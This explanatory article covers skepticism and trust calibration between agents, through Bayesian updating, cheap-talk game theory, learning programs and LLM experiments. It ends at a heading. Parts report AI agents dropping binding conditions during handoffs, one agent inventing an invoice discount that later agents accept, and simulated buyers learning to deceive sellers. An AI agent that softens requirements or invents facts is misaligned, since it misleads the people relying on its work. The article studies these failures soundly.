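# Skepticism and trust calibration between learning agents

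## What does it mean to discount or reinterpret another agent's signal?

Trust calibration is the match between how much an agent trusts a partner on a given task and how reliable the partner is at that task. It comes up whenever one agent, the receiver, depends on another, the sender, for information it cannot observe itself. The sender gives a signal, which may be a message or an action that others can observe. The receiver then decides how far to believe the signal, whether to treat it as evidence for something other than its literal content, and whether to spend resources checking it. Skepticism means discounting, reinterpreting or ignoring a signal because of what one believes about its sender. Philosophers have argued over skepticism for centuries, and engineers study it in cockpits and on ships. It has recently become a practical concern for software agents that learn from experience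 and hand work to one another.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) gives the example of Joan, whose friends can generally trust her about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Joan knows as much about prints in the shop as she does at dinner, and she may use the same words to describe them, but in the shop she would be more likely to say those words about a poor print.

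Something similar happens among AI agents, programs that use large language models to carry out multi-step tasks. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one agent works out that a condition must hold before anyone acts, then hands the job to another. They confirmed that the first agent had identified the condition, kept everyone's permissions fixed, and varied only the handoff. When the second agent received the first agent's judgment directly, every condition remained binding. When the judgment passed through a compressed summary or a merged plan, the condition repeatedly became a caveat that the second agent could acknowledge and set aside. *Maat* (2026), which proposes rule-based checks at each handoff, describes a result of such losses in which one agent invents a discount, the next treats it as settled, and a customer gets a wrong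 invoice.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the basic account. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. It depends on the sender's habits, so the same signal from two senders can give the receiver quite different evidence. For example, a receiver might assign a claim a probability of 0.5, which is odds of 1, and know the habits of three senders.

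| Sender | Says "yes" if true | Says "yes" if false | Ratio of a "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.50 | never happens |
| Mostly reversed | 10% | 90% | 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Taken at face value, a "yes" means that the claim is true. A receiver discounts a signal when it moves its belief less than the face value would warrant, as when it stops at 0.82 after a "yes" from the fairly accurate sender. It should ignore the sender that always says "yes", because that sender's answer is the same whether or not the claim is true. It should reinterpret a "yes" from the mostly reversed sender as good evidence that the claim is false, which lowers its belief to 0.10. If it dismissed that signal as unreliable, its belief would stay at 0.5. The mostly reversed sender is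 the most informative in the table, since its "yes" counts nine to one against the claim, while the fairly accurate sender's "yes" counts only four and a half to one in favor.

*Information correction and fusion using belief functions* (Pichon, 2019) models discounting with belief functions, which let an agent leave part of its belief uncommitted. Suppose a sensor reports that an aircraft is a glider or a helicopter, and the receiver thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the sensor is unreliable, meaning that its report is as useless as the time on a broken watch. The receiver puts 0.9 of its belief on "glider or helicopter" and leaves 0.1 on "glider, helicopter or airplane", which covers every possibility. *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion* generalizes the scheme to sources that may also lie. If the receiver thought that the sensor might know the answer and be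 reporting the opposite, it would shift a corresponding share of its belief onto "airplane", the only option the report left out.

People seem to treat an unreliable speaker's claim as evidence against it, rather than just ignoring it. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one vehicle over another, which the buyer takes as a reason to prefer the other. In their test, 99 participants rated how convincing claims were from 0 to 10 (one was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough), then rated them again after learning who had made them. Reliable speakers, such as a clinical nurse specialist, raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, while unreliable ones, such as a drug addict, lowered them by 0.72. In a repeat with 79 people from an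 online marketplace for small paid tasks, reliable speakers raised the ratings by 2.23 and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.73.

If the participants had treated the unreliable speakers as noise, their ratings would not have changed. The fall is therefore some evidence of reinterpretation. But participants gave their first rating with no speaker specified, so they could have imagined an ordinary, sensible one. They would then also have lowered the rating on hearing that the speaker was a drug addict, without taking anything as evidence for its opposite.

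### When the receiver is unsure of the sender

Receivers seldom know a sender's habits as exactly as in the table. Suppose the receiver thinks it equally likely that the sender is honest and right 90% of the time or that it says "yes" to everything. Belief in the claim again starts at 0.5. If the claim is true, the chance of a "yes" is 0.95, the average of 0.9 and 1. If it is false, the chance is 0.55, the average of 0.1 and 1. The ratio is about 1.73, so a "yes" raises belief only to 0.63, compared with 0.90 if the receiver were certain the sender was honest.

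The receiver also learns about the sender from the same "yes". An honest sender would say it half the time here and the habitual yes-sayer every time, so the probability that the sender is honest falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Only an honest sender ever says "no", so a "no" would prove the sender honest and lower the receiver's belief in the claim to 0.10.

One message therefore changes the receiver's beliefs about both the claim and the sender's honesty, and those beliefs then depend on each other. Suppose the sender takes a fresh look and says "yes" again. A receiver that tracks all four combinations (honest or not, true or false) raises its belief in the claim only slightly, from 0.63 to 0.64. A receiver that treats 0.63 and the 1/3 probability of honesty as independent gets 0.70, which is too high. It ignores that if the claim is false, a sender who has already said "yes" is almost certainly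 the one who always does, and would have said "yes" again regardless. Over a long series of messages, this becomes the separate problem of learning from a sender's track record, meaning the past accuracy the receiver has observed.

Whether a message raises or lowers the receiver's trust depends on how the receiver thinks a dishonest sender would behave. If a dishonest sender flips a coin instead of always saying "yes", the receiver trusts the sender more after a plausible claim and less after a surprising one. A "yes" to a claim that the receiver already gave a probability of 0.9 raises the probability that the sender is honest from 0.5 to 0.62, while a "yes" to a claim that it gave a probability of 0.1 lowers it to 0.26.

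People seem to judge a speaker's reliability partly by whether the speaker's claims match what they expect. In a companion experiment, Collins and colleagues had 131 participants rate speakers before and after reading their claims. Expected claims raised the speaker's rated reliability by 0.45 points out of 10, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. In the repeat study, expected claims again raised ratings (by 0.51), but unexpected ones lowered them by only 0.20, too small a drop to distinguish from no effect. Judging speakers this way is reasonable for a receiver who has no other information, but it means a sender who is right about something surprising loses credibility.

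Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built a version of this inference into software for AI agents that take advice from another agent. The software first extracts the action that the adviser recommends. A language model that is not shown the adviser's wording then scores that action from −1, directly against the goal, to 1, ideal. A score of v counts as a likelihood of (1 + v)/2 that the adviser is benevolent and (1 − v)/2 that it is malicious, and Bayes' rule uses these to update the estimated probability that the adviser is benevolent. The software moves only part of the way to the new estimate, and less far when the score is close to zero. Malicious advice scored −0.47 on average in their tests, and one such piece of advice would lower the estimate only slightly, from 0.5 to about 0.44. The method depends on the language model's judgment of the action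 because the software receives no information about how the advice turned out.

### Competence, motive and content

A signal can be worthless because the sender does not know the answer, or because the sender wants the receiver to believe it regardless. Sperber and colleagues accordingly ask two things of a reliable informant: competence, which is having genuine information, and benevolence, which is intending to share it. The failures look different in the arithmetic. Ignorance drags the ratio of every message toward 1. A motive is choosier. If Joan praises every good print in her shop and nine out of ten poor ones, her praise has a ratio of 1.11 and hardly helps the buyer. Her admission that a print is poor is conclusive, because she never says so of a good one. (Joan may also adjust what she says to the skepticism she expects, and then her habits are no longer fixed.)

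*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) defines lying as saying something one believes is false with the intention that someone else believe it. An informant who is sincerely wrong is therefore not lying, however much damage the error causes.

The weakened requirements that Sun and colleagues found don't fit very well with doubts about either the sender's knowledge or its motives. The first agent had judged correctly, and nothing in the set-up gave it a reason to hide the obstacle. The requirement was weakened in the handoff, so a receiver that checked only the sender's knowledge and motives would find nothing wrong and still be misled. The likelihood ratio still covers this case because it compares how often such a caveat appears when there is a hard stop behind it with how often it appears when there is none. If handoffs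 regularly soften requirements, a mild caveat is evidence of a strict requirement, and the next agent should read it that way.

Competence and motive are properties of the source, but a receiver can also check the content of a message, meaning how well it fits with itself and with what the receiver already believes. The two checks trade off against each other, as examples from Sperber and colleagues show. When a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, the listener rejects the claim. When Gil looks to be in his early twenties but says he is 29, the listener corrects the guess, since Gil should know his own age. When Lucy, whom the listener trusts, says that Gil is only 22, but the listener had believed he was a doctor, the listener has to revise either the trust in Lucy or the belief about Gil's profession. With a logical proof, the speaker hardly matters because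 the conclusion follows from the premises.

Checking a report's content can reveal flaws that knowing about its sender would not. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six language models a report whose 95% confidence interval, the margin of error around an estimate, was 0.06 percentage points wide on a sample of 2,400. An honest sample of that size could not be so precise. The models nearly always found this flaw when they reviewed the report by itself. When they had to combine it with three other sources, they evidently did not apply the same check, because the report shifted their estimates about as much as one with a valid interval would.

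Bad data can also easily pass a shallow content check. *Maat* distinguishes well-formed data from data that obeys the relevant business rule, and a well-formed invoice can still list the wrong price. The "skeptical" agents that Top and colleagues describe from earlier work in logic have a related weakness. They reject a lie only when it contradicts what they already believe, so they don't catch lies about subjects on which they have no beliefs.

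Researchers dispute whether people run such checks all the time. Truth-default theory, which Top and colleagues summarize, holds that people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found support for such a default by teaching participants made-up facts about Hopi words ("A Monishna is a star") and distracting some of them just as they learned whether each was true. As predicted, distracted participants remembered false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that participants had no reason to care about those statements. When a later experiment used falsehoods that had consequences, such as that Patrick is a good father, participants no longer accepted them automatically. Sperber and colleagues also question how anyone could notice grounds for suspicion without already being a little watchful. They compare this watchfulness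 to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still pay some attention to where everyone is going. On this view, people can be vigilant and still trust others, as long as the trust isn't blind.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the expectation that a partner's contribution is sound. Reliance is acting on that contribution without checking it. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people work with machines, makes a similar distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. The two often go together, but an operator can trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or the benefit doesn't justify the effort. A busy person may also act on a doubtful figure because checking it would cause more trouble than the error would. An observer therefore can't simply infer trust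 from behavior alone. Some definitions make the distinction less clear. The most widely cited one, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to action than an expectation is.

Overtrust is trusting a partner more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trusting it less than that. They give industrial examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a faulty navigation system and sailed off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills undertrusted automated controllers and rejected them, though the controllers could have helped.

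A receiver can have the right amount of trust on average and still be badly calibrated. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to the particular function in use or to the machine as a whole. The table of three senders shows roughly how much information is lost when both are poor. Suppose a receiver meets the fairly accurate sender and the mostly reversed one equally often and cannot tell them apart. A "yes" then moves its belief from 0.50 to 0.48, so it learns almost nothing. If it knew which sender was speaking, its belief would move to 0.82 for the accurate one or 0.10 for the reversed one.

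## How much can a receiver learn from a sender who wants something else?

A sender with a stake in the result may change what it says once it sees how the receiver interprets its messages. If buyers start to trust Joan's praise less, she may praise her poor prints more warmly. Economists study this problem with a model of cheap talk, meaning messages that take no effort or money to send and that the receiver cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model, and researchers still use it as the benchmark for how people and programs communicate when their interests differ.

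In the model's best-known version, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1, the state, and every value is equally likely. The sender sends a message and the receiver then picks an action, which is also a number. The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal:

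receiver's loss = (action − state)²

sender's loss = (action − state − b)²

Both sides know these rules, including the size of b. A department head who asks a finance office for money is in roughly the sender's position, since she knows what the work will cost and wants somewhat more than that.

### Why exact reports fail and ranges survive

Suppose b is 0.1, so the sender wants an action 0.1 higher than the state, and the receiver believes whatever number it hears. When the state is 0.3, the sender says 0.4 and gets exactly the action it wants. A receiver that catches on will subtract 0.1 from every report, so the sender will add 0.2, and the receiver will have to subtract 0.2. Inventing a new code doesn't help, because if one message meant "exactly 0.3" and another meant "exactly 0.4", the sender would send the second when the state was 0.3. Exact reporting is therefore never an equilibrium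 (a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing only its own).

Vaguer messages can be credible because they rule out small exaggerations. Suppose the sender can say only "low", for states below 0.3, or "high", for states above it. The receiver's best response is the middle of the range, so it acts at 0.15 after "low" and at 0.65 after "high". No sender then gains by lying. A sender at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so it has no preference between the messages. A sender at 0.2 would like 0.3. Saying "low" makes the action 0.15 too low, but saying "high" would make it 0.35 too high, so the sender tells the truth. A sender at 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65 than to 0.15, so it says "high".

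The split has to fall at 0.3. If it falls at t, the receiver's two actions are t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and the point halfway between them is t/2 + 1/4. A sender at the split wants t + b, so it is indifferent between the two actions only if t + b equals that halfway point. This gives t = 1/2 − 2b, or 0.3 when b is 0.1. With more than two ranges, the same reasoning shows that each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would have lengths of x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 for any positive x, so the sender can convey at most two distinct messages.

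As the bias grows, the split moves toward 0 and reaches it when b is 1/4. A sender at state 0 would then like an action of 0.25, exactly halfway between 0, the action it would get by revealing its state, and 0.5, the receiver's best action with no information. With any larger bias, even this sender would rather the receiver learned nothing, and no message can be informative.

In general, the largest possible number of messages is −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. The last column of the table shows how much the messages reduce the receiver's average squared error, compared with always acting at 0.5.

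| Bias | Most messages possible | Where the ranges split | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The ranges are narrowest for low states, because a sender that wants a higher action can be precise when its report goes against its interest but has to be vague about high states. Joan's admission that a print is poor is credible for much the same reason. With a bias of 0.1, the report "low" rules out every state above 0.3 but is equally likely at 0.1 and at 0.2, so the receiver should fully believe that the state is in that range but not treat the report as evidence for any particular state within it.

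This vagueness hurts the sender too. If it could commit to reporting the exact state, the receiver would act on the truth and the sender would lose only b², or 0.01. With two ranges, the sender loses about 0.041 on average. But once it has seen the state, it always does better by shading the report.

At every level of bias there is also what economists call a babbling equilibrium. The receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. Blanket suspicion can therefore make messages uninformative even when the two sides want almost the same thing. The table shows only the most a receiver could learn, and the model alone does not determine which equilibrium a given pair will reach.

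### When exaggeration has a price

Analysts at brokerage firms tend to inflate their recommendations of stocks that their own firm is underwriting, and their clients can allow for this. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) explains such inflation with a model in which lying lowers the sender's payoff. In the paper's example, the payoff falls by an extra k times the squared distance between the sender's claim and the truth. This loss might represent a penalty after an audit, the effort of faking the figures or a dislike of lying.

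The sender now inflates its claim until a little more exaggeration would cost as much as it gains. The inflation behind a claim of m comes to

(b/k) × (1 − e^(−km/b))

which starts at zero for the lowest claim and soon levels off near b/k. With b at 0.1 and k at 1, a sender at 0.4 claims about 0.5. The receiver expects this, takes off 0.1 and acts at 0.4. Nobody is fooled, but the sender can't simply stop exaggerating, because the receiver would read an honest claim of 0.4 as 0.3.

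The sender cannot claim more than 1, so it has less room to exaggerate near the top of the scale. Kartik concentrates on equilibria in which the receiver learns the lower states exactly, while senders in the highest states all make the top claim. In the example, every sender above about 0.86 claims 1, and the receiver responds with 0.93. The messages remove 99.7% of the receiver's squared error, compared with 63% when lying carries no penalty. The sender's average loss, including the penalty for lying, falls from 0.041 to about 0.019. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) found that when the scale has no upper limit, even a tiny penalty for lying allows the sender to reveal every state.

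A receiver in this situation should lower each claim by the expected inflation. If it discarded the claims as biased, it would lose nearly everything the sender knows. To make the correction, it needs a good estimate of k, how much the sender loses by lying. If k were really 0.5, inflation would be close to 0.2, and a receiver that subtracted only 0.1 would choose an action about 0.1 too high.

Gullible receivers can have the same effect as a penalty for lying. Suppose the sender thinks there is a chance q that the receiver will take its claim literally. A wild exaggeration could then lead to an action that is too high even for the sender, so the sender has a reason to hold back. Kartik shows that this is equivalent to a lying penalty of q/(1 − q), except that the penalty is smallest when the claim matches the sender's ideal action instead of the truth. When the sender's bias is small, the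 presence of some gullible receivers can therefore make messages more informative for skeptical ones.

### What learning programs do

All these results describe where two sides could settle, but agents that learn by trial and error might never get there. The early evidence was discouraging. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of neural networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network received only its own values for the items. Some pairs could send each other strings of symbols that had no built-in meaning and were not binding.

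Networks that learned from their own reward alone gained nothing from the symbols. They collected 75% of the best possible joint reward with the symbols and 77% without communication, and their messages were mostly one symbol repeated. When they could also see each other's actual offers, they collected 87%. Networks that shared a common reward did learn to use the symbols, which raised their score from 95% to 99%. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. But they did not compare the networks trained on their own reward with the most informative equilibrium of the game, so those networks' failure to use the symbols could have come from the conflict of interest or from the way they learned.

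Later work favors the second explanation, at least for simpler games. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) describes one exception to the early failures. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021), the states lay on a circle, and neural networks learned to communicate even when the sender had a bias. But researchers have no full account of the equilibria on a circle, so it is hard to tell whether the networks communicated as much as they could have.

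Condorelli and Furlan therefore went back to the original game, with six evenly spaced states, six messages and eleven actions. Their sender and receiver were simple programs that each kept a table of how well every choice had worked in every situation. Each program usually took the best choice and occasionally tried another, less often as time went on. Neither had a model of the other's motives or any memory of earlier rounds beyond its table. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, with up to 10 million rounds per simulation. They measured informativeness by normalized mutual information, the share of the receiver's uncertainty about the state that the message removes. It runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for a message that identifies the state.

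Every pair of programs converged, nearly always to an equilibrium or very close to one, and the messages became less informative as the bias rose. Using only six states changes the model's limits, so exact reporting is stable up to a bias of 0.1 and babbling is the only equilibrium above 0.3. Between those two values, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They did worse with small biases, where exact reporting would have been stable but they learned it only when the bias was almost zero. Programs that experimented for longer came closer to the best equilibrium.

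These findings also held when Condorelli and Furlan changed the number of states and the shape of the losses. In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver could end up worse off than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender gained. That can't happen in equilibrium, because a receiver that responds optimally can always choose to ignore the messages.

A parallel study suggests that the outcome also depends on how quickly the receiver adapts. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) paired a similar learning program, as sender, with a receiver that always knows the sender's current habits and responds perfectly to them. They proved that once the bias exceeds half the gap between neighboring states, this sender never settles into any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2,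 it kept changing what its messages meant. It lumped the highest states together, and in each state below them it learned to use the message of a higher state, until the lowest state's old message had almost fallen out of use. The receiver then treated that message as nearly uninformative and responded with an action near the middle, which made the message attractive to the sender in middle states, and the cycle continued.

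Both sides did better on average with this constant inflation than in the best equilibrium. The sender's messages below the cutoff stayed close to exact, and the receiver kept up with their changing meanings. A receiver that updated more slowly would probably lose much of this advantage, and Calvano and colleagues expect that communication might even collapse into babbling. Their sender also never stopped experimenting, whereas Condorelli and Furlan's programs gradually did, so the receiver alone may not explain the difference between the two results.

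Calvano and colleagues also found that a receiver's caution can teach a sender to exaggerate even when the two want exactly the same thing. Because the sender sometimes experiments, any message might have come from any state, so a sensible receiver moves its action a little toward the middle. A sender that sees a low state then gets an action slightly too high, which it can correct by reporting an even lower state. With enough experimentation, these corrections spread until the most extreme states share messages. In simulations that began with exact reports, the programs lost some precision but kept at least 98.5% of the possible benefit.

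### Senders who reveal more than they should

Language models behave differently again, because they already have a language and habits of using it. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight of them in the sender's role. They told each model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and collected 39,569 messages in all. A statistical procedure played the receiver, learning from the messages and true states what each sender's reports usually meant.

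| Bias | Informativeness in the best equilibrium | Informativeness of the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The figures are normalized mutual information, which gives more weight to fine detail than squared error does. They exclude one model, Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required message format in 16.4% of its replies.

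The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports came within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. A receiver that takes such a report literally does what the sender wants, while one that knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number.

A receiver would do worse by treating these models as equilibrium players than by believing them. Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the state is 0.38, so the model reports 0.50. A receiver that accepts the report is off by 0.12, while one that assumes equilibrium play concludes only that the state is above 0.26, acts at 0.63 and is off by 0.25.

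When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges to use, some could produce the equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, but the older models without extended reasoning never did. Using ranges raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The statistical receiver could already correct for a constant exaggeration, so a sender that gave exact information lost only b², and vagueness added to that loss. Because giving exact information was also in the sender's interest, the experiment gives little guidance on what these models would do against a receiver that rewards vagueness.

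People also reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) had participants play Crawford and Sobel's game in a laboratory. Senders' messages conveyed more about the true state than they would in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more. Average payoffs were nonetheless very close to the equilibrium prediction. Receivers should have earned more if they had made full use of the extra information, so they probably misread some of it. Condorelli and Furlan cite the same experiment as a case of slight under-communication, which is the opposite of what Cai and Wang report.

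The experiments weaken the model as a forecast of how a particular sender will behave, but they don't cast doubt on its mathematics. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that equilibria with ranges exist, and the theorem stands. The model's prediction that messages become less informative as interests diverge has held up well for both people and language models. Its predictions that senders will speak in ranges and will reveal a certain amount have done much worse. A receiver that can observe how the sender talks would be unwise to base its skepticism on the size of the conflict alone.

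Overcommunication may also depend on how hard the game is and how long people play it. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found it again among Taiwanese participants in a game with five states, but the same people came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three states. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) found that two competing senders exaggerated more over time and that communication broke down. A receiver who kept correcting for the amount of exaggeration in the early rounds of that game would have corrected too little by the end.

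## How does suspicion arise in agents that only pursue reward?

Condorelli and Furlan's programs learned to interpret a biased sender's signals over as many as 10 million rounds. An agent that deals with a stranger only once can't practice this way, so it would have to work out from the stranger's situation why a signal might mislead. People seem to do this when they haggle. A house buyer pretends not to be very interested to get a better price, and an experienced seller ignores the act.

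*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a small version of this bargain. The buyer and seller try only to maximize their own payoffs, and both have theory of mind, the ability to reason about another agent's beliefs and desires. The buyer never says what it likes, but the seller can watch what it chooses. With enough theory of mind, the buyer uses its choices to mislead the seller about its tastes, and the seller stops taking those choices at face value.

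### The game

The buyer starts in a T-shaped corridor with an apple at one end and an orange at the other. It walks to one of them and eats it. The seller sees which fruit the buyer took and knows how far away each one was, but doesn't know how much the buyer likes either. In the second stage, the seller sets a price for each fruit. In the third, the buyer has to buy one at the seller's price.

buyer's payoff = (value of the fruit it walks to − distance) + (value of the fruit it buys − price)

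seller's payoff = price of the fruit the buyer buys

Alon and colleagues require the buyer's values for the two fruits to add up to 10, and they do the same for the distances and the prices. If the apple is worth 8 to the buyer, the orange is worth 2, so the seller has only one number to estimate.

The constraint also increases the conflict between buyer and seller. If the apple is worth r to the buyer and costs m, the buyer gains r − m by buying it. The orange is then worth 10 − r and costs 10 − m, so the buyer gains m − r by buying that instead. The buyer gains nothing if the prices match its values, but any mismatch makes one fruit a bargain. The buyer therefore benefits when the seller misjudges its tastes, and the seller can judge them only from the walk.

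### Planning around another agent

The agents plan with an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes one agent in a world it can't fully see. The agent gives each possible state of the world a probability, revises the probabilities after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, both immediate and later.

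In the standard example, a tiger is behind one door and a prize worth 10 is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door costs 100. Listening costs 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. One growl from the left makes it 85% sure the tiger is there, and a second makes it 97% sure, so listening twice can be worth the cost.

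An ordinary POMDP can only treat another agent as noise. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011), which first appeared in 2005, extends the POMDP so that an agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a world state and a model of the other agent. A model can include what the other agent prefers, what it can perceive, and what it believes. The first agent uses each model to predict what the other agent would do, then shifts its belief toward the models that predicted best.

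The partner's beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent, which may include beliefs about the partner, and so on. No program can compute this endless series exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off at a fixed depth, with an agent at the bottom that has no model of other agents.

Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that a game can have several, and that an equilibrium doesn't specify how an agent should respond to a partner who departs from it. In their framework, an agent makes its best response to what it expects the partner to do. It doesn't have to choose among equilibria, but its behavior depends on its assumptions about the partner, and ultimately on how the agent at the lowest level of reasoning behaves.

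### Up the ladder

Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1, and the levels alternate between buyers and sellers. Every agent above the lowest level assumes its partner is exactly one level below it.

The ToM(−1) buyer is naive. It treats the walk and the purchase as separate decisions and takes no account of the seller watching. It doesn't always take the better fruit, but follows a softmax rule, which makes an option more likely the more it pays:

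chance of taking the apple = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (payoff from the apple − payoff from the orange)))

When β is 0 the buyer chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the better fruit more reliably.

The ToM(0) seller infers the buyer's tastes from its walk using inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from behavior to the rewards that would explain it. If the naive buyer walks 8 steps for an apple, the apple is probably worth at least 8 to it, and the seller charges slightly less than that. The seller multiplies each possible price by the chance that the buyer would pay it, given what the seller believes about the buyer's tastes, and picks the price with the highest result.

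The ToM(1) buyer models this seller's reasoning. Before walking, it simulates taking each fruit, predicts what the seller would infer and charge, and adds its gains from the walk and the later purchase. It will therefore walk to the fruit it likes less if the later saving is large enough.

The ToM(2) seller expects this. It uses Bayes' rule just as the ToM(0) seller does, and their beliefs differ only because they assume different buyers. For each possible value of the apple, they calculate:

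ToM(0) seller: new belief ∝ prior belief × chance that a ToM(−1) buyer makes this choice

ToM(2) seller: new belief ∝ prior belief × chance that a ToM(1) buyer makes this choice

The ToM(2) seller needs no separate setting for distrust, since its skepticism comes entirely from its likelihoods. The last agent, the ToM(3) buyer, plans around the ToM(2) seller just as the ToM(1) buyer plans around the ToM(0) seller.

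### An illustration with two kinds of buyer

The simulated seller considers every value from 0 to 10, but a smaller, invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the seller thinks two kinds of buyer are possible and equally likely. Apple-lovers value the apple at 8 and the orange at 2, and orange-lovers value the apple at 2 and the orange at 8. The apple is 4 steps away, the orange is 6 steps away, and β is 0.5.

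A naive apple-lover gains 4 by taking the apple and loses 4 by taking the orange, so it takes the apple 98% of the time. A naive orange-lover loses 2 with the apple and gains 2 with the orange, so it takes the apple 12% of the time.

Now suppose the seller charges 8 for whichever fruit the buyer took and 2 for the other. An orange-lover that takes the orange gains 2 on the walk and nothing on the purchase. If it takes the apple instead, it loses 2 on the walk but can then gain 6 by buying an orange for 2, for a total gain of 4. An apple-lover has no reason to bluff because it would lose too much by walking to the distant orange. The orange-lover benefits from bluffing only while the apple is less than 5 steps away.

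Buyers still choose partly at random, so suppose that orange-lovers who plan ahead take the apple 80% of the time and that apple-lovers behave as before. The two sellers then draw very different conclusions from the same choice.

| Seller that sees the buyer take the apple | Apple-lovers it expects to take it | Orange-lovers it expects to take it | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the buyer prefers apples | Shift in belief |
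|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 98% | 12% | 8.2 | 0.89 | 0.51 bits |
| Skeptical | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.008 bits |

The skeptical seller is right to barely change its belief about which fruit the buyer prefers, since most buyers now take the apple whichever fruit they prefer. If the buyer had taken the orange, the skeptical seller would still have been 92% sure that the buyer preferred oranges.

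(Alon and colleagues also use a β of 0.5, but they call it an inverse temperature in one place, which is how the example treats it, and a temperature in another. If it is a temperature, their buyers choose much less randomly than the ones here.)

### Measuring deception and skepticism

The last column of the table is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For new probabilities p and old probabilities q, it is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all the possibilities, and it is zero only if the probabilities haven't changed. Alon and colleagues use the divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after the walk to measure how much the seller believes the signal.

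The same formula measures how wrong the seller's model of the buyer is, by comparing how the buyer chooses with how the seller assumes it chooses. In the example, the trusting seller is right about apple-lovers, so the divergence for them is zero. It expects orange-lovers to take the apple 12% of the time, but they take it 80% of the time, so the divergence for them is 1.77 bits.

They measure what the buyer reveals using mutual information, as Condorelli and Furlan did, but in bits instead of as a share of the receiver's uncertainty. With two equally likely kinds of buyer, it can't exceed 1 bit. Naive buyers in the example reveal 0.66 bits, but this falls to 0.07 once orange-lovers start to bluff. These measures only describe what happened and don't affect any agent's reward.

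The divergence between the seller's old and new beliefs reflects changes that the average estimate doesn't, including changes in uncertainty. If a choice confirms what the seller expected, the average may stay the same while the uncertainty shrinks, and the divergence is then above zero. It is zero only if the seller ignores the choice.

A lower divergence is not always a sign of greater skepticism, although Alon and colleagues treat it as one. A trusting seller also changes its belief very little after an uninformative choice, and a skeptical seller can change its belief more than a trusting one, as some of their results show.

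### What the skeptical seller does

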